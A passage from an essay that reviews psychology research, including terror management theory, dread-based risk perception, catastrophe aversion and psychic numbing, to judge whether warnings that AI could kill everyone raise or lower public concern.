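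- The run of successes is a little too good. Even if each study had a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, all five would succeed only about 8% of the time.
- Many religions teach that the world will end. Believers might accept such an article because they already expect something of the kind, and the unrelated article in the second study can't rule this out. (It is less of a worry for the effect of symbolic immortality, because there the researchers compared believers with other believers.)

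In addition, agreement with an article measures how likely readers think its claims are, not how personally concerned they are. A believer who accepts that humanity will end may do so because the prospect doesn't bother her. Acceptance doesn't imply support for precaution either. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* describes a survey in which people who thought that divine forces control the end of the world were less likely to support preventive measures.

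Campaigners often ask people to think of their children and grandchildren. If the finding about symbolic immortality holds, this appeal could make some listeners less willing to believe that extinction is possible, even as it gives them more reason to care.

### When there is nothing left to defend

A listener may refuse to believe that extinction will happen, to protect her hope of being remembered. She might instead believe it and lose interest in being remembered. *Apocalypse Now* (Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast, 2025) reports signs of this. The study combined an apocalyptic, destructive or neutral video with a mortality salience manipulation, then measured how readily thoughts of death came to participants' minds and how strongly they defended their worldview.

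Thoughts of death came most readily to people who had both watched the apocalyptic video and received the reminder. Their defence of their worldview fell, although the theory predicts that they should have defended it the hardest. *Thoughts of Human Extinction under Mortality Salience Reduce Worldview Defense* (2024), an earlier poster by the same team, reports that the merely destructive video did not have this combination of effects.

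Rihs and colleagues conclude that people defend their culture to live on through it, and that this is pointless if nobody will be left. The comparison between the apocalyptic and destructive videos is valuable because it comes close to separating extinction from a catastrophe with survivors, but two videos can differ in many other ways, including how frightening they are. The researchers also take the extra thoughts of death as a sign that people were using more immediate defences, which is strange if those defences are meant to get rid of such thoughts.

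Weaker worldview defence is not the same as dismissing a warning. The experiment can't show whether people who no longer see much point in standing up for their culture might see more point in preventing the disaster or might give up altogether.

In *The Effects of Personal and Collective Mortality Salience on Individualism* (2004), Emiko Kashima and colleagues had Australians and Japanese think about either their own death or a collective one. This is almost exactly the comparison needed to test shared-fate framing, but the study measured individualism, which can change without people becoming any more worried. The reactions also depended on nationality and self-esteem. If the effect of thinking about collective death varies this much between two countries, a general rule about how people respond to it is unlikely to hold.

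Earlier experiments had found that reminders of death make people more hostile to their enemies. In *Drawing Attention to Global Climate Change Decreases Support for War*, Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues (2012) found that these reminders instead moved participants towards peace when they also thought about the consequences of climate change for the whole world, rather than about a local disaster. Sharing a danger seems to have widened the group that participants wanted to defend. This is encouraging for international cooperation on AI, but the experiments measured attitudes to war, and participants' concern about climate change may not have changed.

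A collective danger may not even make people think of death. In *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?*, Leung, Chew and Caltabiano (2024) asked 203 people to write about their own death, a severe flu pandemic, a mild one or dental pain. Participants then completed word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin", a common test of whether death is on someone's mind. Even writing about their own death had no significant effect. In a second study, the researchers timed how fast 163 people recognised words. The pandemic topic sped up recognition of words about death compared with the other topics, but it also sped up recognition of positive words, so the effect may have had little to do with death.

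### A disputed effect

The wider evidence for the theory is also in doubt. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 mortality salience experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the reminder and the outcome, which is large for social psychology. But journals prefer to publish positive results, and the effects found in small, successful experiments tend to be too large. Results like the difference between $455 and $50 among 22 judges often shrink when someone repeats the study.

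In Many Labs 4, the best-known attempt to check this effect, seventeen laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment in which American students who had written about death more strongly preferred the author of a pro-American essay to the author of an anti-American one. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers, and others worked out the details themselves. Neither group found an effect of the size Burke's team reported, although the project had data from 1,550 people after exclusions, enough that it would almost certainly have detected one.

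Pyszczynski, Armand Chatard and Gilad Hirschberger replied that the project had departed from its plan. The plan called for at least 40 participants in each condition, but some laboratories had fewer. When the three researchers excluded those laboratories, the effect appeared in the remaining laboratories that had followed expert advice. Their complaint is fair, but the positive result depends on a subset of the data. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the results under many combinations of exclusion rules, and the evidence mostly pointed to no effect.

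*Not so terrifying after all?* (2023) reports a further set of failed replications, although its introduction describes nearly 40 years of supporting evidence as robust. In an online experiment with 210 people, a COVID-19 passage meant to remind readers of death made them less punitive towards two hypothetical criminals, the opposite of the effect on the judges.

One part of the theory has done better. In *Registered Replication Report* (2025), Rife and colleagues at 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and found that reminders of death make thoughts of death come to mind more easily. But the effect was stronger straight after the reminder than after a delay, which is a problem for the standard account.

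Terror management researchers often find worldview defence only after a delay. They explain the delay by saying that people at first suppress thoughts of death, which later rebound. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that this explanation is contradicted by the new result that thoughts of death are easiest to reach just after the reminder, when they should be hardest to reach. Leung and colleagues describe a related experiment by David Trafimow and Jamie Hughes, in which participants told to avoid thinking about death had more thoughts of death than the others.

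The safest conclusion is that a reminder of death makes people think about death, most strongly right afterward. It is much less certain that the reminder then makes them defend their worldview, which is the effect that would make warnings about AI backfire.

### The argument against "everyone dies"

Trippenbach and colleagues offer the terror management argument as one of three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. (The others are that people underestimate exponential growth and that AI takeover has no connection to their own experience.) It has roughly four steps:

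1. A message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" reminds listeners that they will die.
2. Reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing worldview.
3. This defence leads them to play down, avoid or reject information about death.
4. Most of the public will therefore notice such a message, because it is bold, and then dismiss it.

They acknowledge that their use of the theory is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

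The message plausibly reminds people of death, and the replication by Rife and colleagues lends this claim some support. But their participants received a deliberate reminder, while someone who passes a poster for a book may look at it for only two seconds. A milder message, such as the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, would probably be an even weaker reminder.

The claim about worldview defence faces the replication problems described above. Even if it is true, it doesn't predict whether a given listener will become more or less concerned. In the bail experiment, only students who already disapproved of prostitution became much harsher. *Focus theory of normative conduct and terror management theory* describes four studies in which the effect of a death reminder depended on the values participants had just been thinking about. After a prompt about pacifism, for instance, the reminder made them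 more pacifist. By the same logic, a man who admires technology companies might defend his worldview by scoffing at a warning about AI, while his neighbour, who has never trusted those companies, might become keener to regulate them. The warning would then probably widen the gap between them rather than lead both to dismiss it.

Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research on advertising as evidence that reminders of death make people resist change. *How mortality salience hurts brands with different personalities* (2024) does propose that people avoid change after such reminders, and that brands with an "exciting" personality therefore suffer more than others. One of its studies found that the attacks of 11 September 2001 lowered consumers' opinions of brands. But advanced AI would itself be a very large change, so if thoughts of death make people resist change, a warning about AI might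 increase support for slowing it down.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people reject information about death. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Rosenblatt and colleagues for it, but that paper is about how people treat those who break or uphold moral rules, and the judges in it were not given a warning to accept or reject. For the claim that people are reluctant to talk about death, they cite a paper on patients with advanced cancer, whose title, *Death talk and relief of death-related distress*, suggests that talking about death can help. The studies by Lifshin and colleagues would have been better support, because their participants resisted a prediction of human extinction. In the fourth of those studies, however, the resistance followed thoughts of symbolic immortality, not thoughts of one's own death. So if an extinction message does provoke denial, it may do so because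 it threatens everyone, and a warning that stressed only the listener's own death might provoke less.

Polls suggest that most people do not dismiss the message. Most American adults agreed with the *Statement on AI Risk* when pollsters asked, and most now say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Defensive people might agree with a pollster and then stop thinking about the matter, which would fit AI's low rank among public issues. But people also stop thinking about things because they are busy or because the danger seems far off. Trippenbach and colleagues note that internet searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low apart from small peaks, and extinction was the least persuasive of six themes in their own message test. Neither finding is better evidence of terror than of indifference.

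Trippenbach and colleagues consider an obvious counterexample, the AI safety community, whose members heard that AI might kill them and responded by changing careers. They suggest that these people are unusual in being able to face reminders of death and remain effective, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of it. That may be true, but they offer no measurements of how either group reacts to such reminders. Without measurements, the theory can fit any reaction, because people who don't turn away can be counted as exceptions.

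The 1983 film *The Day After* is harder to reconcile with terror management theory. It is a drama about nuclear war that showed American viewers the deaths of people much like themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that succeeded in drawing attention to an issue. If stark reminders of death led most people to dismiss a message, this film should have failed. Trippenbach and colleagues explain its success by pointing out that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War, so nuclear destruction was not remote from their experience. That may well be right, but this explanation relies on familiarity and would work just as well if terror management theory were false.

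## The view that a danger to everyone is dreaded more

The success of *The Day After* is less puzzling if people dread catastrophes more than other dangers. This view comes from research on risk perception, where "dread" refers to a group of correlated ratings that includes fear, lack of control, fatal consequences and catastrophic potential. A danger that would kill everyone seems bound to score high on this measure. But most of the evidence compares very different hazards, so it is harder to show that the score would be high because everyone would die.

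### Thirty hazards and nine scales

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues introduced the method in 1978 to find out why people fear some technologies far more than the death tolls seem to justify. *Rating the Risks*, an early account of this work, describes how students, members of the League of Women Voters and a community service club, and experts judged the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got a 20.

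The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, but lay people's scores followed it only moderately. The students and League members ranked nuclear power riskiest, while the experts thought it much less risky. Lay people's expectations of a bad year partly explained the difference. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The official Reactor Safety Study put the immediate deaths from the worst credible accident at 3,300, and the odds against such an accident in the coming year at about two million to one. Disaster potential could explain most or all of the extra fear of nuclear power, but it mattered little for most other hazards.

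Participants therefore also rated every hazard on nine scales, such as voluntary or involuntary, new or old, and controllable or uncontrollable. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. People usually judged the risks they ran voluntarily to be well known and controllable, for example. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements, and found that two were enough. The average rating of hazard *h* on scale *s*, once standardised, is then approximately

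*r*<sub>hs</sub> ≈ *a*<sub>s</sub>*D*<sub>h</sub> + *b*<sub>s</sub>*U*<sub>h</sub>

where *D*<sub>h</sub> is the hazard's score on the first dimension, dread, and *U*<sub>h</sub> is its score on the second, unfamiliarity. The numbers *a*<sub>s</sub> and *b*<sub>s</sub> are called loadings, and they express how closely a scale follows each dimension. A scale with a loading of 0.8 on dread would share 64% of its variation (0.8 squared) with the dread score. The computer finds the dimensions, but people name them, by looking at which scales have the largest loadings.

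The same two dimensions appeared in all four groups. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, but they saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, less catastrophic and more familiar. *What makes risk acceptable* describes a repeat of the 1978 study with a varied group of Americans almost 40 years later. The ranking of hazards had hardly changed, and the two dimensions still explained it.

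Dread matters more than unfamiliarity for policy. In a 1987 review, Slovic reported that people saw hazards with higher dread scores as riskier and were more likely to want strict regulation to reduce the risk. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, add that people call for stricter rules on high-dread hazards than on low-dread hazards with the same death toll. If a threat to everyone does raise dread, it should increase both personal concern and support for precaution.

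### Scales that pull in opposite directions

Slovic's 1987 review included a chart of 81 hazards and a longer list of scales, which Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, a university course page, reproduces. Several of the scales in the dread dimension have nothing to do with how many people are in danger. A risk can be involuntary, uncontrollable, growing or hard to reduce whether it threatens one person or everybody. The remaining scales do depend on how widely a danger is shared:

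| Scale | High-dread end | Where human extinction would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Globally catastrophic or not | Globally catastrophic | Globally catastrophic |
| Risk to future generations | High | As high as possible |
| Equitable or not | Not equitable | Equitable in exposure, but perhaps not in benefits |

The first scale separates hazards that kill people one at a time from those that kill many at once, so it is the closest to sharing in the sense of dying together. Extinction is at the high-dread end of this scale and the next two. On the last scale, a danger that spares nobody looks fair, and people dread fair risks less. That fits the view that a shared danger feels smaller because nobody can complain of being singled out.

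Fairness had a more specific meaning in this research, however. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe it as the degree to which the benefits of a hazard go to the people who bear its risk. A family living beside a chemical plant might resent the danger because the profits go elsewhere, and would resent it almost as much if the plant endangered the whole county. By this standard, extinction risk from AI could seem very unfair even though everyone is equally exposed. A farmer who has never used a chatbot would die along with the shareholders of the company that built the system, but only the shareholders would have made money from it first.

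So the chart favours the view that universality raises dread, but less decisively than the three-to-one count of scales might suggest. It shows only the direction of each loading, not its size. The scales also overlap heavily, which is why factor analysis could combine them.

### Comparing hazards and changing one

The main objection to this view is that all these results compare different hazards. A nuclear accident could kill thousands of people at once, whereas a bicycle accident usually kills one. But a cyclist also chose to ride and has some control over the outcome, while people living near a reactor didn't choose the risk, can't see radiation and have to trust strangers to control it. Slovic and colleagues suggest that nuclear power's link with nuclear weapons adds to the fear. If people dread reactors more than bicycles, any of these differences could be the reason.

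Factor analysis cannot separate scales that rise and fall together, because it groups them for that reason. *Rating the Risks* reports that ratings of dread and lethality, combined with people's guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted lay judgements of risk almost perfectly. But someone who dreads a hazard is unlikely to call it safe, so the dread rating is close to being another measure of judged risk. It also doesn't follow that making a particular hazard more widespread would make people more worried about it, since two things can be correlated without a change in one causing a change in the other.

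A better test would describe the same hazard to different people and change only the number of victims. *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) reports nine experiments that did almost exactly this.

### As many deaths as people one knows

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero propose that people most fear dangers that could kill about as many people as they have in their social circle, meaning the family, friends, colleagues and others they regularly deal with. For most people this is under 200. They suggest this fear evolved because an early human who lost the whole band would have had little protection from predators and nobody to hunt with. A danger that could kill 100 people should therefore be more frightening than one that could kill 10, but once a danger is large enough to kill everyone a person knows, further deaths should not add to the fear.

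In the first experiment, 83 students in Granada imagined an unknown, deadly disease in their town. Each student was randomly assigned a health forecast of 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths within a week. They rated how afraid they would be on a scale from 0 to 10. Fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but almost the same for 1,000 as for 100. Three smaller experiments, which used the disease again, a leak of poisonous factory fumes and an earthquake, showed a similar pattern.

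In two more experiments with the question reversed, Americans recruited online said how many deaths it would take to make them feel each of five levels of fear. In both, the median answer for the highest level was 100. The 86 participants in the second of these also counted the people in their own circles, and the median was 77.

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero ruled out two simple explanations. Average fear at 100 deaths never exceeded 8 out of 10, so participants had room to give a higher rating for 1,000. The size of the numbers also mattered to people, since other participants rated 1,000 as clearly larger than 100 and expected to be more upset by losing €1,000 than €100.

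Many of the groups were very small. The factory experiment had 30 participants divided among three death tolls. The difference in fear between 10 and 100 deaths was 1.6 points with a standard error of 1.11, which is not significant by the usual standard, although the paper describes it as significant. The overall pattern is better supported. Combining the five experiments that report enough figures gives an estimated rise of about 1.3 points from 10 deaths to 100 and none from 100 to 1,000. The combined data are consistent with a rise of perhaps half a point from 100 to 1,000, but not much more.

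The flat part of the curve is surprising because the participants' own danger should have risen with the death toll. In a town of 50,000 people, a disease that kills 100 at random gives each resident a 0.2% chance of death, and one that kills 1,000 gives each a 2% chance. Participants had reason to be more afraid for themselves as well as for everyone else, but they weren't. If fear doesn't rise even with a tenfold increase in personal risk, it may be too insensitive a measure to detect any effect of sharing the risk.

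The social-circle explanation has weaker support than the pattern itself. In such a town, 100 random deaths would probably not include anyone from a circle of 77. If fear depended on losing one's circle, the same number of deaths should be more frightening in a village than in a city, but town size made no reliable difference. People with smaller circles did need fewer deaths to reach the highest level of fear (a median of 40, against 150 for people with larger circles), but the overall correlation between circle size and the number of deaths needed was only 0.11 and could easily be due to chance. A simpler possibility is that people used 100 as a convenient round number for "a lot of people".

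The last experiment bears on whether people fear a danger more when it threatens them too. Ninety students in Germany rated their fear of a disease that would kill people in Germany, people in Egypt or German tourists in Egypt. The average was 5.6 for people in Germany and 3.5 for people in Egypt. When the disease was in Germany, where the students themselves might catch it, fear was higher for 100 deaths than for 10. Elsewhere the number of deaths made no significant difference. Being in the threatened community thus had at least as large an effect on fear as a tenfold increase in the number of victims.

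The social circle account predicts that a warning that AI could kill eight billion people would frighten a listener about as much as a warning that it could kill a few hundred people in her own town. Shared-fate framing would then neither calm nor further alarm people who already believed the danger could reach them and the people they know. However, the experiments stopped at 1,000 deaths, and every scenario left many survivors. Extinction also differs in kind, because it would end the town, the country and all future generations. Someone who barely distinguishes 100 deaths from 1,000 might still care a great deal about the difference between most people dying and everyone dying.

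These experiments also measured fear alone. A person can be equally afraid of two disasters and still think that the government should spend more to prevent the larger one. (Choices between concentrated and scattered deaths are a more direct test of that.)

### How AI scores

In theory, extinction from AI has almost every quality that makes people dread a hazard. It would be fatal, involuntary, catastrophic and, according to the people who warn about it, uncontrollable. Nuclear power had a similar profile, and two of the three lay groups ranked it as the riskiest of the 30 hazards. But most studies of how people perceive AI cover ordinary applications. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found that the research focuses on health, consumer behaviour and finance. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived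 Risk*, which applies the psychometric approach to tasks that AI might perform, cautions that people may not see AI as a hazard at all.

The closest match to the original method is an April 2025 survey of 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked the workers to rate seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing, identity theft and generative AI. Participants first rated each hazard's overall risk from 1 to 7, then rated the hazard on five scales of dread and four of unfamiliarity.

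Generative AI was the only hazard that combined high dread with high unfamiliarity. Yet it and internet browsing got the lowest ratings for overall risk. Password theft, identity theft and malware were rated riskiest, near the top of the scale, although dread was moderate for all seven hazards.

That combination fits poorly with the view that dread determines concern. For any single hazard, the workers who dreaded it more also tended to think it riskier. But when Carbone and colleagues compared hazards, generative AI stood out for its mixture of dread and unfamiliarity, yet ranked near the bottom for risk. Perhaps the workers had lost passwords, or knew someone who had, while generative AI had never harmed them. The questionnaire defined generative AI as a technology that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT and Gemini among the examples, so workers reading it would not have been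 thinking mainly of extinction.

One of the five dread scales measured whether few or many people are exposed to the risk. A hazard that threatens everybody scores high on this scale by definition, so the total dread score can't be evidence that people dread universal dangers more. The scale also doesn't measure whether those people would die together.

The same workers believed they were less at risk from digital threats than other people of their age and expertise, and the specialists believed this most strongly. Decades earlier, Slovic and colleagues had found that ordinary experience could produce such beliefs. A careless driver gets home safely on nearly every trip, and hears about accidents only when they happen to other people. Experience can mislead people about AI in much the same way, since they have used it every day so far without it causing extinction. But a message that everyone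 would die at least rules out the belief that one is safer than others.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes extinction in its measure of perceived risk, which averages four ratings from 1 to 7. People rate how far they agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm them personally, people in the United States, and future generations. The study uses this average to predict support for slowing AI development or banning advanced systems. Policy support is a suitable outcome, but averaging the four answers hides the difference between fear for oneself and fear for others. Someone who fears only for herself can have the same score as someone who fears only for future generations. The extinction item also measures how likely people think extinction is, not how much they dread it.

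People probably don't worry about AI only because it is unfamiliar. Workers in the Italian survey rated AI the least familiar of the seven hazards, but unfamiliarity had only a weak relationship with perceived risk. If unfamiliarity explained the worry, it should also fade as people get used to the technology. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that American views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even though more people were using AI. Their strongest concern was unintended consequences. This evidence is limited, because a year is a short time and opinions of scientists are not ratings of a hazard.

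### What happens when people pass a warning on

Dread might also affect concern indirectly, through what people tell one another. Most people who hear that AI could kill everyone will hear it from a friend or a social media post rather than from Hinton or Yudkowsky, and the message may change as people pass it on.

Jagiello and Hills studied this with 154 participants in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles containing equal numbers of positive and negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person, who wrote one for the person after, and so on through eight positions. Half the chains were about nuclear energy, a high-dread topic, and half were about food additives, a low-dread one. After the fifth person, every chain split into two branches, and in one branch the sixth person also received the original articles.

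Messages became more negative as they passed along the chain. Overall, 74% of the evaluative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Jagiello and Hills found no significant difference between the two topics when they compared the trends directly (p = 0.62). Position in the chain had a significant effect on negativity for nuclear energy and not for food additives, but without a significant difference between the trends, this is weak evidence that dread makes messages more negative. Participants' own sense of the risk rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, and by about the same amount for both topics.

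The experiment is therefore better evidence that bad news generally tends to displace good news than that dread has a special effect. It used only one topic of each kind, and nuclear energy and food additives differ in many other ways, so it can't show that dread caused the difference in overall negativity. Both topics also had real benefits that people could forget to mention.

In the nuclear chains, people in the sixth position who received the original balanced articles wrote messages about as negative as those written by people in that position who saw only the previous message. But the articles made messages more accurate across both topics, with people who received them distorting 20% of statements, compared with 61% for people who did not. They seem to have copied the facts more carefully while still choosing the alarming ones.

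In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, publicly raised concerns that newly created organisms might escape and cause harm. According to an account quoted by Slovic and colleagues, the public first praised the scientists for their sense of responsibility, but speculation grew, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and people eventually vilified the scientists. Slovic and colleagues think that merely talking about an unlikely danger can make it seem more likely, because the danger becomes easier to imagine and remember.

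A warning of extinction is already about as negative as a message can be, so retelling can hardly make it worse, but it could easily make extinction sound more certain. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* gives no probability, and after a few retellings it might become "scientists say AI will kill us all". Retellings might also drop the condition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and with it the implied remedy of not building it.

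## Whether people give extra weight to deaths that come together

Besides collecting fear ratings, researchers have often asked people to choose between dangers that kill the same number of people on average, with the deaths either bunched together or scattered. In most studies people prefer the bunched deaths, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they dreaded catastrophes more than other dangers.

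### Measuring how catastrophic a risk is

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the independent and common risks both cause 100 deaths on average. Moving from the independent risks to the common one shifts probability from middling death tolls to the extremes of 0 and 1,000. Economists call this shift a mean-preserving spread. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the reverse shift, called a mean-preserving contraction.

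Rheinberger and Treich give an exact test. One distribution of deaths, *d*, is more catastrophic than another, *d*′, if

*E*[*f*(*d*)] ≤ *E*[*f*(*d*′)] for every concave function *f*

Here *E* means the average over all outcomes, and a concave function is one whose graph is straight or bends downward, such as the square root. For the 1,000 people, the average square root of the death toll is about 10 under the independent risks and 3.2 under the common risk. Every other concave function gives the same ordering or a tie, so the common risk is more catastrophic. This test is stricter than comparing variances, because a more catastrophic risk always has a higher variance but the reverse is not always true.

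Many studies use a simpler model in which *d* deaths are *d*<sup>*γ*</sup> times as bad as one. A person with a *γ* of 1 is indifferent between the two risks. If *γ* is 2, the common risk is about ten times as bad as the independent ones, and the person is catastrophe averse. If *γ* is 0.5, it is a third as bad, and the person is catastrophe accepting.

### The conflict with fairness

A wish to treat people equally can lead someone to prefer that deaths come together. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that anyone who prefers to balance risks between people must, other things being equal, also prefer the more catastrophic distribution of deaths.

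Suppose a doctor has one dose of serum for two patients. If she splits it, each has a 10% chance of dying. If she gives it all to one, that patient has a 5% chance and the other has a 15% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way.

| | Serum split equally | One patient gets it all |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dies | 81% | 80.75% |
| Exactly one dies | 18% | 18.5% |
| Both die | 1% | 0.75% |

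If the patients' risks are *p* and *q*, the chance that both die is *pq*, and the chance that neither dies is 1 − (*p* + *q*) + *pq*. When the sum of the risks is fixed, both chances are highest when *p* equals *q*. A doctor who splits the serum to treat the patients equally therefore accepts a slightly higher chance that both die, probably without realizing it.

The proof assumes that the patients' risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this assumption limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, each has a 50% chance of death but they can't both die, so equal risks are compatible with avoiding catastrophe.

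But fairness can also concern outcomes. If a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die, each still has a 50% chance of dying and neither dies while the other lives, although this is the most catastrophic arrangement possible. So when people choose a common risk in an experiment, they may think that mass death is less terrible than scattered deaths, or they may simply dislike singling anyone out.

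### What people choose

Rheinberger and Treich's review lists 19 results from studies in which people made choices about other people's lives. Thirteen showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

The most famous of these studies was published in 1981 by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked participants to imagine that a disease threatens 600 people and the government can choose between two programmes. Under one, exactly 400 people die. Under the other, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. With this wording, 78% of participants chose the gamble. When they described the same programmes in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. In a later version that stated both the deaths and the survivors, 43% chose the certain option, so a small majority accepted the risk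 that all 600 would die.

In such questions, the less catastrophic option also guarantees that some people die, so participants may have chosen the gamble because it offered the only hope of saving everybody. A survey about the London Underground avoids this problem. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% said yes, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Only 23% preferred to spend a fixed safety budget on preventing large accidents.

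The three exceptions are less impressive than they look:

- Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in a technical note also called *Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others or expose all 100 to independent 1% risks. Of 118 participants, 100 approved of the sacrifice. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to expose everyone.
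- A French study found strong catastrophe aversion, but its participants were 22 senior administrators who were responsible for local safety and may have had their jobs in mind.
- A study of electricity generation found that people focused on how many a nuclear accident would kill and neglected how unlikely it was. Rheinberger found no such aversion when he asked about road accidents, so the reaction may be to nuclear power rather than to large death tolls.

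Rheinberger and Treich offer several explanations for the general pattern. When participants divided a scarce serum among 100 islanders, nearly all chose equal doses and nearly all called that option fairer, which suggests that fairness drove the choice. In Rheinberger's study, participants said the authorities should answer for a series of small accidents but saw a rare large one as bad luck. People also tend to overweight small probabilities, which should make rare catastrophes seem worse. Since most participants accepted catastrophes anyway, some other influence was probably stronger.

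These results count against the view that people dread a danger more because its victims die together, but they are weaker evidence about warnings of extinction. Participants acted as officials deciding the fate of strangers, so their choices didn't show their personal concern, and most of the scenarios endangered fewer than 1,000 people. If the pattern held at any scale, people would prefer a 10% chance of extinction to the certain death of 800 million, since the first offers a 90% chance that nobody dies. Some might, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared risks of up to 200 million deaths, argued that losing two-thirds of the American population would be far worse than losing 200 people a million times over, because a country can recover from the smaller losses one by one.

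### Two risky villages

In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) had participants face the risk themselves, in a computer game where disasters could lose them points. They combined seven experiments with 841 students in total. In each of 400 rounds, a student chose a house in one of three villages and earned points that counted towards a small cash bonus. One village was safe. In another, disaster struck in about 1 round in 100 and hit 90 of the 100 houses. In the third, it struck in about 1 round in 10 and hit 9 houses. Each house in either risky village therefore had a 0.9% chance of being hit in a given round, and the average damage was the same in both.

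Of the students whose first disaster was large, 52% (211 of 404) left the village at once, compared with 28% (78 of 277) of those whose first disaster was small. Students who stayed after a large disaster also hesitated for longer. The dread view predicts this result, since the personal loss was identical.

Large disasters caused a stronger reaction on the next round, but they made little lasting difference to which risky village students chose. When all three villages were equally profitable on average, students chose the two risky ones almost equally often over the whole experiment, in 30% and 29% of rounds. When the risky villages became less profitable, students chose the one with large disasters in 23% of rounds and the one with small disasters in 25%.

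Even the immediate reaction may come partly from the map. After a large disaster, it showed a village of blackened houses, so moving next door must have looked pointless. After a small one, about a third of students moved to another house in the same village. Counting all moves, not just those out of the village, shrinks the gap to about 74% after a large disaster against 63% after a small one. The other houses were empty, so nobody lost anything when they burned. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to the visible scale of a disaster, not how they feel about other victims.

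Whether a disaster hit a student's own house mattered far more than how large it was. A direct hit raised the share of students who moved house by 53 percentage points for large disasters and 45 for small ones. When a disaster hit neighbouring houses but spared the student's own, the share rose by only 14 points for large disasters and 8 for small ones. Disasters in another village made no difference. If warnings work in the same way, telling listeners that a danger threatens them personally will matter more than telling them that it threatens everyone.

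### Numbing

People might accept catastrophes partly because of psychic numbing, the tendency for concern to grow more slowly than the number of victims. In the model above, this means a *γ* below 1. Rheinberger's study of road accidents estimated *γ* at 0.84, which makes an accident that kills 100 people only about 48 times as bad as one that kills a single person. Anyone with a *γ* below 1 will prefer one accident that kills 100 people to 100 accidents that kill one person each. The accidents in that study killed very few people, though, so the estimate may not hold for large death tolls.

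Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found a related effect. Participants thought that saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer people were at risk overall, so that saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 seemed better than saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tested 4,799 people in five rounds of data collection. Both repeats of one original study found this numbing effect, but all three repeats of another found the reverse, with people preferring to save the smaller proportion. The effect evidently depends on how researchers ask the question.

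The evidence is also mixed for the stronger claim that compassion falls as the number of victims grows. *Epidemiology of compassion* cites an analysis of 41 studies in which larger groups of victims had a negative effect. But *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* reports that people felt more compassion for many children than for one when a well-known experiment was repeated with well over 1,000 participants.

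A recent experiment seemed to show a large numbing effect, but its design exaggerated it. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people to imagine that they were government ministers with up to £100,000 for each of several flood projects. They allotted £13,175 on average to save one person in the UK, but only £7.04 per person to save a group of 10,812. The budget forced most of that fall, since even the full £100,000 would have come to just £9.25 each. Numbing shows more clearly in the figures for small groups. Participants gave £2,972 per person to save five people, or about £14,900 in total, which is hardly more than they gave to save one.

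In a brain scanner, the same participants read headlines about real people in danger. Their responses to threatened lives in the UK declined as the numbers grew, while their responses to a possible loss of money increased. The scan results are at most suggestive because there were so few participants.

Numbing would explain why a listener isn't a billion times more worried about eight billion deaths than about eight, but not why she might worry less about a shared danger than about a private one, unless compassion actually falls as the number of deaths rises. It may not apply to her at all, because in most of these experiments a safe onlooker decides how much to help strangers, whereas she would be in danger herself. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero argue that fear for one's own community has a different cause from numbing.

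### Deaths that leave no descendants

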